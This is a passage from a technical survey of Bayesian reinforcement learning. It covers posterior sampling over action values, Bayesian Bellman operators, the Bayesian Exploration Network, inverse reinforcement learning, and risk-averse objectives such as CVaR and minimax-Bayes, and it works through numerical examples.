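The true variance is 15.7. The starting value is δ times the value after the first success, so the later variance of 25 should be multiplied by the average of δ², which is 0.425. The 2020 equation uses the average of δ, 0.65, instead. Luis and colleagues subtract the difference, 0.225 × 25 = 5.6, from the local uncertainty, so the local uncertainty can become negative. If every transition and action is deterministic, δ can only be 0 or 1, so δ² equals δ and the 2020 bound is already exact.

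The equality also depends on the independence assumption that fails in the survival process described earlier. Treating the steps of that process as independent gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 for the value instead of the true 7.9, so an agent that relied on the equation there would be far too confident.

### Ensembles with random priors

An ensemble can represent uncertainty about action values without a model or a variance equation. Each member is a network that estimates Q using its own bootstrapped targets. If a member's estimate for B is 10, its estimate for A is trained towards 9, and if its estimate for B is 0, its estimate for A is trained towards 0. The members' disagreement about B therefore carries over to A and does not shrink with repeated visits to A. The agent picks one member at random and follows it for an episode, which is a form of posterior sampling. Methods of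 this kind are said to use randomised value functions.

An ensemble of value networks can represent uncertainty about an action only if its members disagree about that action's value. Networks trained on data without rewards may all predict values near zero, even for states they have never seen. In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed adding a different fixed random network to each trainable one. Training fits the sum to the data, but where there are no data, the random networks keep the members' predictions different.

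In a simple case this gives exact posterior samples. Suppose an unknown value has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation of it, with noise of variance 1, is 2. The posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2. To create an ensemble member, draw x from the prior, add fresh noise z to the observation, and choose the value v that minimises

(2 + z − v)² + (v − x)²

The solution is (2 + z + x)/2, which also has mean 1 and variance 1/2. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, note that the match is exact for linear models with normal noise but only approximate for deep networks. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, takes less computation. However, they relay the objection that its spread does not shrink as data accumulate, so the agent may keep choosing poor actions.

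### What a posterior from bootstrapped targets describes

Guo and colleagues object more generally to methods based on bootstrapped targets. The targets depend on the current estimate of Q, so the likelihood changes whenever that estimate does. The posterior also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate.

*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) explains that fitting a Bayesian regression to bootstrapped targets gives a posterior over the Bellman operator, not over Q, because each target is a noisy observation of the operator's output for the current estimate, Q̂. The operator takes a value function and returns the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

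In the example with A and B, if Q̂ assigns B a value of 5, every target at A is exactly 4.5. After 100 visits, the agent can justifiably be certain that the operator's output at A is 4.5, but not that A is worth 4.5, since A is worth either 9 or 0.

The agent looks for a Q̂ that equals the posterior mean of the operator's output. The posterior changes with Q̂, and methods that ignore this leave terms out of the gradient. Their updates do not minimise any fixed objective and may never converge. Fellows and colleagues (2021) derive updates that include the missing terms. They also prove that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the true operator, or on the closest one the model can represent, even when inference is approximate.

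The framework also explains the common deep Q-learning practice of computing targets with an older copy of the network. In the ensembles with random priors, using this copy follows from approximate inference about the operator. When the paper extended those ensembles to continuous actions, they solved control tasks on which soft actor-critic, a leading method at the time, failed because it explored too little. The consistency result applies when the agent has plenty of data, but it does not establish that the agent explores efficiently before it has that much data.

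### A likelihood from Bellman's equations

Guo and colleagues avoid bootstrapped targets by treating the whole table of optimal action values as the unknown. Rearranging the Bellman optimality equation gives the expected reward that any such table implies:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

If rewards are deterministic, each observed reward rules out every table that implies a different reward. If rewards are noisy, the formula gives the mean of the reward distribution. The method assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities or learns their exact values the first time it tries an action. The paper covers undiscounted tasks that end in a terminal state, but the construction also allows discounting.

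In the two-option problem, the table has two entries, Q_u for the unknown option and Q_s for the sure one. A reward of 0.6 from the sure option gives the equation

Q_s − 0.9 max(Q_s, Q_u) = 0.6

The solutions form a bent line on which either Q_s = 6 and Q_u is at most 6, or Q_u is above 6 and Q_s = 0.6 + 0.9Q_u. Trying the unknown option adds a second equation, which leaves only the point Q_u = 10, Q_s = 9.6 if the option pays 1, or Q_u = 5.4, Q_s = 6 if it pays 0. A follow-up paper, *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026), proves that for deterministic rewards, every new state-action pair reduces the dimension of the posterior by one.

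A prior that is neutral about the action values in the table can still contain strong, unintended assumptions about rewards. Let Q_u and Q_s have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. At first, each option is equally likely to be better. After one payment of 0.6 from the sure option, the exact posterior probability that the unknown option is better falls to about 2%. If the sure option is better, its reward is a tenth of its value, so under this prior its reward is probably close to zero. If the unknown option is better, the sure reward is the difference between two widely spread numbers, so a reward as small as 0.6 is unlikely. With a belief about θ instead, the probability would stay at one half.

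### Sampling the exact posterior

A Markov chain almost never lands on a line or surface by chance, so Guo and colleagues allow a small error ε, the tolerance, in each equation. They then update a set of particles, each a full table of action values, by sequential Monte Carlo:

1. New observations enter with a loose tolerance, so that no small group of particles takes almost all the weight.
2. The algorithm tightens the tolerance in stages. At each stage it reweights the particles, resamples them if necessary, and moves them by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses gradients to propose long moves.
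3. If the particles stop moving effectively, the algorithm loosens the tolerance again. If they keep moving but the error in the equations no longer improves, it stops tightening.

The agent draws one particle and takes the actions with the highest values in that table until the episode ends.

The test was Deep Sea, the grid in which every step towards the treasure has a small penalty. An agent that moves at random in a 10 × 10 grid reaches the treasure once in 512 episodes. With 20 particles, the new method's regret levelled off after about 200 episodes, while the regret of a 20-member ensemble of Q-networks kept growing. Guo and colleagues also measured how many episodes it took for average regret to fall to 0.5 on grids up to depth 40. This number grew as about d^3.4 for depth d, compared with d^6.8 for posterior sampling over models. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the learning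 time by about 11 for the new method and 111 for the older one.

Part of this advantage comes from the new method's assumption that one observation is enough to learn a transition completely, whereas a Dirichlet belief remains uncertain. The experiment only partly corrected for this difference by counting each observation ten times for posterior sampling over models. Each result is an average over just five runs.

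The main drawback is the amount of computation. Every Hamiltonian move evaluates the likelihood of all the data so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of observations. The larger grids needed 100 particles and a tolerance chosen in advance from pilot runs. Using random subsets of the data would reduce the work but bias the posterior.

### When the tolerance is too loose

Ho and colleagues show that a loose tolerance can blur the posterior and also leave the data unable to rule out extremely large action values. In one of their examples, an agent can return to its current state or move to the goal, and either action gives a reward of −1. There is no discounting, so the true values are −2 for returning and −1 for moving to the goal. If a table gives returning a higher value than moving, the reward it implies for returning is that value minus itself, which is zero. The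 actual reward is −1, so the error is 1 whether the table's value for returning is 5 or a million, and the data fit both equally well.

With ε = 2 and a prior standard deviation of 10, the posterior probability that returning forever is optimal is about 79%, even after the agent has tried both actions. With ε = 0.25, it is below 1%. This error never occurs with the exact posterior. A discount factor below 1 also limits the problem. A prior that excluded endless loops would too, but nobody has yet designed a suitable one.

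A tight tolerance makes sampling harder. For small problems, Ho and colleagues compute the relaxed posterior exactly, without a Markov chain. It is a mixture of truncated normal distributions, one for each combination of best actions, so two actions in each of 15 states give 32,768 terms. On a Deep Sea grid of depth 5, the exact posterior with ε = 0.01 quickly concentrated on the best policy. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not find that policy reliably, even with 2,000 iterations per episode. At ε = 0.1 and above, the agent using the exact posterior kept choosing inferior policies after it had tried every action.

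They also compared the posterior with three versions based on bootstrapped targets, computing all of them exactly to avoid sampling error. The Bellman posterior had lower regret at tolerances of ε = 0.01 and 0.1, but one of the other versions did better at 0.02, and all of them failed at 0.5 and above. The tolerance therefore mattered at least as much as the likelihood.

### The Bayesian Exploration Network

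The distributions so far concern values that leave out future learning. The Bayesian Exploration Network, or BEN, which Fellows and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an attempt to learn the Bayes-adaptive value itself without a model of the transitions. Its Q-network is recurrent and reads the whole history h. After each action, the target is

b = r + γ max_a′ Q(h′,a′)

In the two-option problem, the correct target for the unknown option is either 10 or 5.4, which average to the Bayes-adaptive value of 7.7. The sure option's target is always 7.53. BEN's distribution is over the next target, not the action value, which is a single number.

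Fellows and colleagues prove that averaging over targets gives the same result as averaging over rewards and next states. A network that matches its average target at every history is therefore Bayes-optimal for the chosen prior and model. Averaging over targets has the advantage that a target is one number, while a state may have many dimensions. A standard method of estimating distributions needs 19 samples to reach a mean squared error below 0.1 for a two-dimensional normal distribution, and 842,000 for a ten-dimensional one.

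The other two networks are normalising flows, which turn simple random noise into a more complicated distribution through a series of learned transformations. The first models the aleatoric uncertainty in the target, given parameters φ. The second models the epistemic uncertainty by approximating the posterior over φ. Earlier methods usually assumed normally distributed targets, but a normal distribution poorly describes an option whose target is either 10 or 5.4.

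Fully training the Q-network at every history would be intractable, so BEN takes a few gradient steps after each observation, with several steps on the posterior for each step on the Q-network. It can also train on the prior before it starts acting.

Using only the targets as evidence can lose information. In the tiger problem, a hint for the left door and a hint for the right door leave the agent in equally good positions, so the correct targets are the same and an update based on them alone would not change the belief about where the tiger is. The theorem avoids this by keeping the full history in the posterior, but the likelihood used in training contains only the targets. The paper's tiger test used a hand-coded first flow and replaced the second with an exact posterior calculated from the hints, so it tested only the training of the Q-network. With 20 gradient steps per observation,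 BEN came close to the Bayes-optimal return.

### Search and rescue

The larger test used all three networks. An agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid with 28 doors along its edges. Four doors have a victim behind them and eight have a hazard. Rescuing a victim gives a reward of 10, opening a hazard's door gives −100, listening gives −1, and moving gives 0. Listening gives noisy signals about the distance to each victim and hazard. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of about −27, so the agent has to learn to listen first.

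In one experiment, the agents started with no knowledge of the task and faced a new arrangement every 245 steps. BEN reset its belief each time but kept its Q-network, so it could reuse what the tasks had in common. It collected more reward than both an ensemble with random priors and a non-Bayesian agent with memory. The ensemble did better than the non-Bayesian agent but never learned to listen. When BEN was given examples of how movement works and the average reward for opening a door beforehand, it learned what the signals meant in the early episodes and found all the victims immediately in later ones.

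In the last experiment, BEN trained on related simulated grids and then had a single episode in a new one. Fellows and colleagues report that it rescued every victim and avoided every hazard. In their appendix, however, a version without memory rescued a similar number of victims but hit about ten times as many hazards as BEN, which implies that BEN hit some.

They present this version as an ideal form of averaging optimal values over the posterior. But it uses only the current state, whereas averaging over the posterior would use a belief based on every signal so far. The comparison therefore shows that memory helps in this task, but not that BEN is better than greedy averaging.

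BEN did best with two layers in the flow that models aleatoric uncertainty. One layer could not represent the targets well enough, and four made the set of possible models too broad to learn with the available training. Less training on the prior also lowered the return. Much of BEN's success in a single episode therefore depended on suitable simulations, as is also true of networks trained across tasks.

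### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Sometimes θ is a reward function that the agent infers from another person's choices. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a Bayesian version in 2007. The likelihood depends on the action values. A common assumption is that the person knows θ and chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(κQ*_θ(s,a)), where a larger κ means fewer mistakes.

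Suppose a demonstrator with κ = 1 faces the two options. If θ = 1, the unknown option is worth 10 and the sure option 9.6, and the demonstrator picks the unknown option 60% of the time. If θ = 0, the values are 5.4 and 6, and the demonstrator picks the unknown option 35% of the time. Seeing the demonstrator pick the unknown option once raises the agent's probability that θ = 1 from 0.5 to 0.63. Seeing five choices of the sure option in a row would instead lower it from 0.5 to about 0.08, and the Bayes-optimal policy would then never try the unknown option. With κ = 10, a single choice of the unknown option would raise the probability from 0.5 to above 0.99, so the conclusion depends heavily on how reliable the agent assumes the demonstrator is.

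A direct calculation has to solve the MDP for every candidate reward function. If the transition probabilities are known, the agent can instead place the distribution on the action values and recover the rewards by rearranging the Bellman equation. For example, values of 10 and 9.6 imply rewards of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 and 9.6 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.6. This requires no planning, but the prior should still describe plausible rewards. Demonstrations do not correct every error in the prior, because adding the same constant to all rewards in the two-option problem would not change the demonstrator's choices.

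## Risk, worst cases and wrong priors

The Bayes-adaptive value is an average over the belief, so it can hide bad outcomes, and the belief may be wrong. In the two-option problem, trying the unknown option is worth 7.7 on average, but the decision maker gets either 10 or 5.4, and 5.4 is less than the 6 that the sure option guarantees. The 7.7 also depends on the prior probability of one half.

### Worst cases, percentiles and tail averages

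The most cautious alternative is to choose the policy that does best in the worst of a given set of models. This is the objective of a robust MDP. In the two-option problem, the worst case is 5.4 for trying the unknown option and 6 for taking the sure one, so the decision maker always takes the sure one. This gives up 1.7 on average to avoid a possible loss of 0.6. The choice would be the same even if θ = 1 had a probability of 0.999, because the worst case does not depend on probabilities.

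A percentile objective uses the posterior probabilities. At level α, a policy's score is the highest value it reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − α. Trying the unknown option scores 5.4 at any level below 0.5 and 10 above it. However, a percentile does not measure how bad the outcomes below it are. If θ = 1 had a probability of 0.95, trying would score 10 at the 5% level even if the bad case had a value of −1,000.

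Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. For the unknown option, CVaR is 5.4 for α up to 0.5 and 10 − 2.3/α for larger α, so the decision maker tries the option if α is above 0.575.

A risk measure can apply to epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or both. The table compares the unknown option with a lottery that pays a total of 10 or 5.4 on the toss of a fair coin. It gives their values when CVaR with α = 0.5 applies to each kind of uncertainty and the decision maker averages over the rest.

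| Uncertainty covered by CVaR | Unknown option | Coin lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Aleatoric | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Both | 5.4 | 5.4 |

### Risk at each step and risk over the whole return

*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a risk measure once, to a policy's overall performance. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies one at every step, inside the Bellman equation. These objectives can give different values for the same policy. If a policy uses ten independent options once each, and each pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, the average of the worst half of outcomes (CVaR at the 50% level) is 0 for each option, so applying CVaR at every step gives a total of 0. Applying it once to the total gives about 3.8, because all ten options are very unlikely to pay 0.

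Planners still apply a risk measure at each step because doing so preserves the Bellman equation. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) ask which risk measures over a whole return satisfy a Bellman equation on physical states alone. They consider measures that depend only on the distribution of the value and never score a better outcome lower. If the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, only the worst case and the best case qualify. The mean qualifies only if the probabilities are redrawn at every step.

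Their example is a process that gives a reward of 1 per step and survives each step with an unknown probability, uniform between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, its average value is 1.386, but substituting that into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives 1.347. The two values differ because survival is evidence about the unknown probability, and the physical state does not include that evidence. Adding the belief to the state fixes this for the mean.

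*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) replaces the expected value of the next state with a posterior percentile at each step. A low percentile penalizes uncertainty, and a high one adds an exploration bonus. With plenty of data, the estimate shifts on average by about z_α σ/√n, where z_α is the standard normal distribution's α-percentile, σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value and n is the number of visits. With σ = 2 and 100 visits, α = 0.1 lowers the estimate by about 0.26 and α = 0.9 raises it by the same amount.

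The shift fades as n grows, but a cautious agent may never collect the data needed to reduce it. In the two-option problem, an agent that plans for the worst case never tries the unknown option. Song and colleagues therefore start with low percentiles and raise them over time, fastest for actions the agent has rarely tried. They prove that Bayesian regret over T steps then grows at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

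They also show that percentiles at each step can guarantee a percentile of the whole value, but only if the level at each step is much stricter. With ten states, a 5% guarantee requires a level of about 0.5% at each step.

### A two-layer objective

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses an inner risk measure for randomness under a given θ and a separate outer one for uncertainty about θ. The paper illustrates the difference with a policymaker who cares about the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution.

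Suppose two income distributions are equally likely. In one, the poorest 5% earn 4 and everyone else earns at least 10. In the other, the poorest 5% earn 10. If the two are pooled, the poorest 5% earn 7 on average, which doesn't show that the poorest group might earn only 4. A two-layer objective takes the average for the poorest 5% under each distribution, 4 and 10, then averages the worst half of these results, which gives 4.

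Han and colleagues apply both layers at every step. Their algorithm samples models from the posterior, computes the inner risk under each and combines the results with the outer measure. It holds the posterior fixed during planning, so it ignores the value of what the agent could learn from an action. The agent explores by sometimes acting at random. If this exploration never stops and every state is reachable from every other, the posterior converges to the true model, and only the inner measure still has an effect.

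In one test, agents bet on the number of heads in ten coin tosses. They trained with a 0.6 chance of heads per coin and then faced chances between 0.3 and 0.9. Using CVaR instead of the mean as the outer measure lowered the worst cost. But CVaR did worse than the mean when the agents hedged two stock-index options using real prices. Losses were 401 and 190 yuan with CVaR, 96 and 99 with the mean, and 455 and 253 with a standard hedging formula. Each hedging test covers only one price history, so the results are weak evidence about which measure is better in general.

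### Risk-averse tree search

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which covers both kinds of uncertainty. It uses the fact that CVaR at level α equals the lowest expected return an adversary can cause by changing the outcome probabilities, if each can be multiplied by at most 1/α. With α = 0.8, the adversary can raise the probability of θ = 0 from 0.5 to 0.625, which lowers the value of trying the unknown option from 7.7 to 7.125.

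The planner includes the adversary's remaining budget, α, in the state. After each outcome, it multiplies α by the factor the adversary applied to that outcome. After a payment of 0, α becomes 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the agent maximises the ordinary mean from then on. After a payment of 1, α becomes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The search resembles BAMCP but has extra nodes for the adversary's moves. It cannot draw θ once at the root, because the adversary's permitted moves depend on the outcome probabilities at each node. It must therefore compute the posterior throughout the tree, which rules out complex priors.

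In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 and can bet in six rounds. The chance of winning is unknown and has a prior mean of 0.91. In a driving task, the agent does not know how long different types of road take to drive. The table gives average returns over all 2,000 test episodes and over the worst fifth of them.

| Planner | Betting, all | Betting, worst fifth | Driving, all | Driving, worst fifth |
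|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 59.4 | 17.1 | 50.2 | 21.5 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 38.3 | 27.8 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 25.4 |

Caution lowered the average return in both tasks. In the betting game, planning with α = 0.2 raised the return in the worst fifth of episodes by 3 but lowered the average return by more than 12. With α = 0.03, the planner hardly bet. A planner that used CVaR with α = 0.03 in the mean model kept betting and lost everything in the worst 3% of episodes. In the mean model, the chance of losing six rounds in a row is below one in a million, but under the prior it is about 1.9%, because the same unknown probability governs every round.

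The adversary formulation, however, inherits a flaw from the method it extends, which Chow and colleagues introduced in 2015 for known MDPs. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that this method can overestimate CVaR and choose a worse action. In one example, it estimates a value of 100 when the actual value is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and risk level is optimal for every starting risk level.

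The same problem can occur in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Suppose the first observation reveals which of two equally likely models is true. In one model the agent receives 4, and in the other it chooses between a sure 3 and a coin toss for 0 or 10. With α = 0.5, the agent achieves the best CVaR, 3, by planning to take the sure 3. The game against the adversary has a value of about 3.29, because the agent sees how much of its budget the adversary has used before the agent chooses. Rigter and colleagues' proposition that the two values are always equal is therefore wrong, although their planner did well in the tests.

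### Putting risk into the utility

Defenders of averaging reply that a decision maker who dislikes bad outcomes should include that dislike in the utility function and then maximise average utility. If G is the total return, the utility −exp(−λG) gives more weight to bad outcomes as λ grows. A decision maker with this utility tries the unknown option if λ is below about 1.15. The state must also include the discounted reward received so far, but the Bayes-adaptive calculation is otherwise unchanged.

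This reply covers CVaR too, because CVaR at level α is the maximum over y of

y − E[max(y − G, 0)]/α

For the best y, a policy that maximises CVaR also maximises the average of min(G, y), a utility that counts any return above y as y. With α = 0.5 in the two-option problem, the best y is 6. The average utility is then 5.7 for trying the unknown option and 6 for the sure option, so the decision maker takes the sure one. Han and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with reducing CVaR to an ordinary MDP by enlarging the state. Searching over y also avoids the flaw in the adversary method.

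However, a utility function applied to the total return treats the unknown option and the coin lottery identically, since both give 10 or 5.4 with equal probability. Someone who is averse only to epistemic uncertainty has to apply the utility function to the expected return under each θ instead. This averages over chance within each model, so only differences between models count as risk.

### How much the prior matters

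Let q be the prior probability that θ = 1. As shown earlier, trying the unknown option is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.13. An error in q causes a loss only if it crosses this threshold, but the loss can then be large. For example, if q is really 0.5 but the decision maker believes it is 0.1, the loss is 1.7. The threshold also depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99 it is only about 0.015, because there is more time to benefit from a good result.

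Most priors stop mattering with enough data, but a wrong prior can keep the decision maker from collecting that data. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the decision maker has a Beta(1,9) belief about an option's success rate and a sure alternative of 0.6. They never try the option, even if its true success rate is 0.75 and about 34 tries would typically raise the posterior mean above 0.6.

Forced exploration, as in Han and colleagues' algorithm, prevents this but can reduce reward. If θ = 0, an agent that tries the unknown option on 1% of steps, regardless of what it has learned, loses 0.006 per step on average, forever.

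More data cannot correct a prior that gives the true model zero probability, since Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood. Suppose an option succeeds 70% of the time, but the prior allows only 50% and 90%. As data accumulate, the belief moves towards 50%, which is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A decision maker who could instead take a certain reward of 0.6 will therefore almost certainly abandon the option eventually, although its average reward is 0.7. A prior that spreads some probability over the whole range from 0 to 1 would avoid this error.

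### Planning for the least favourable prior

Another response is to choose a policy that does well under any prior. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, proposed this for MDPs, and Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. They describe a game in which nature chooses the prior and the agent chooses a policy, without either seeing the other's choice.

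If nature minimises the agent's reward, it can choose a prior under which every reward is zero, and the agent learns nothing about how to act. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore let nature maximise Bayesian regret, the expected shortfall from what an agent that knows θ would earn. In the two-option problem, trying the unknown option has a regret of 0.6 if θ = 0 and none if θ = 1. Taking the sure option forever has a regret of 4 if θ = 1 and none if θ = 0. The least favourable prior maximises the smaller of the two expected regrets, 0.6(1−q) and 4q. This happens at q ≈ 0.13, where the two choices are equally good.

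At that prior, trying the option and never trying it are both Bayes-optimal, but never trying it risks a regret of 4. The minimax policy instead tries the option at the start with probability 4/4.6, or about 0.87, and otherwise takes the sure option forever. Its expected regret is about 0.52 whichever value θ has. If q is really one half, this protection against a wrong prior lowers the expected reward by 0.22, from 7.7 to about 7.48. Always trying the option has only a slightly higher maximum regret, 0.6, so the uniform prior already gives a fairly robust policy here.

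Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the game has a solution if there are finitely many MDPs and steps and the rewards are known. It is not known whether this extends to infinite families such as Dirichlet priors. For a bandit with two success-or-failure options and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they found that the least favourable prior was about Beta(0.8,0.8) for each option. This prior changed with the discount factor and the number of options, so it does not describe what anyone should believe about the options.

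In tests on sets of 16 random MDPs, the minimax policy also had a much lower worst-case regret than the policy optimal for a uniform prior. The solution could only be approximated for MDPs with five states and unknown transition probabilities, but the resulting policy was still the most robust of the three compared across six priors.

A decision maker who knows something about the prior can limit the worst case to priors consistent with that knowledge. If q is known to lie between 0.3 and 0.7, trying the unknown option is worth at least 6.78 under every permitted prior, so the decision maker doesn't need to settle on a single prior. If q is only known to lie between 0.05 and 0.5, the better option depends on the prior. The decision maker then has to choose between maximising the worst-case average return, which favours the sure option, and limiting regret, which favours usually trying the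 unknown one.
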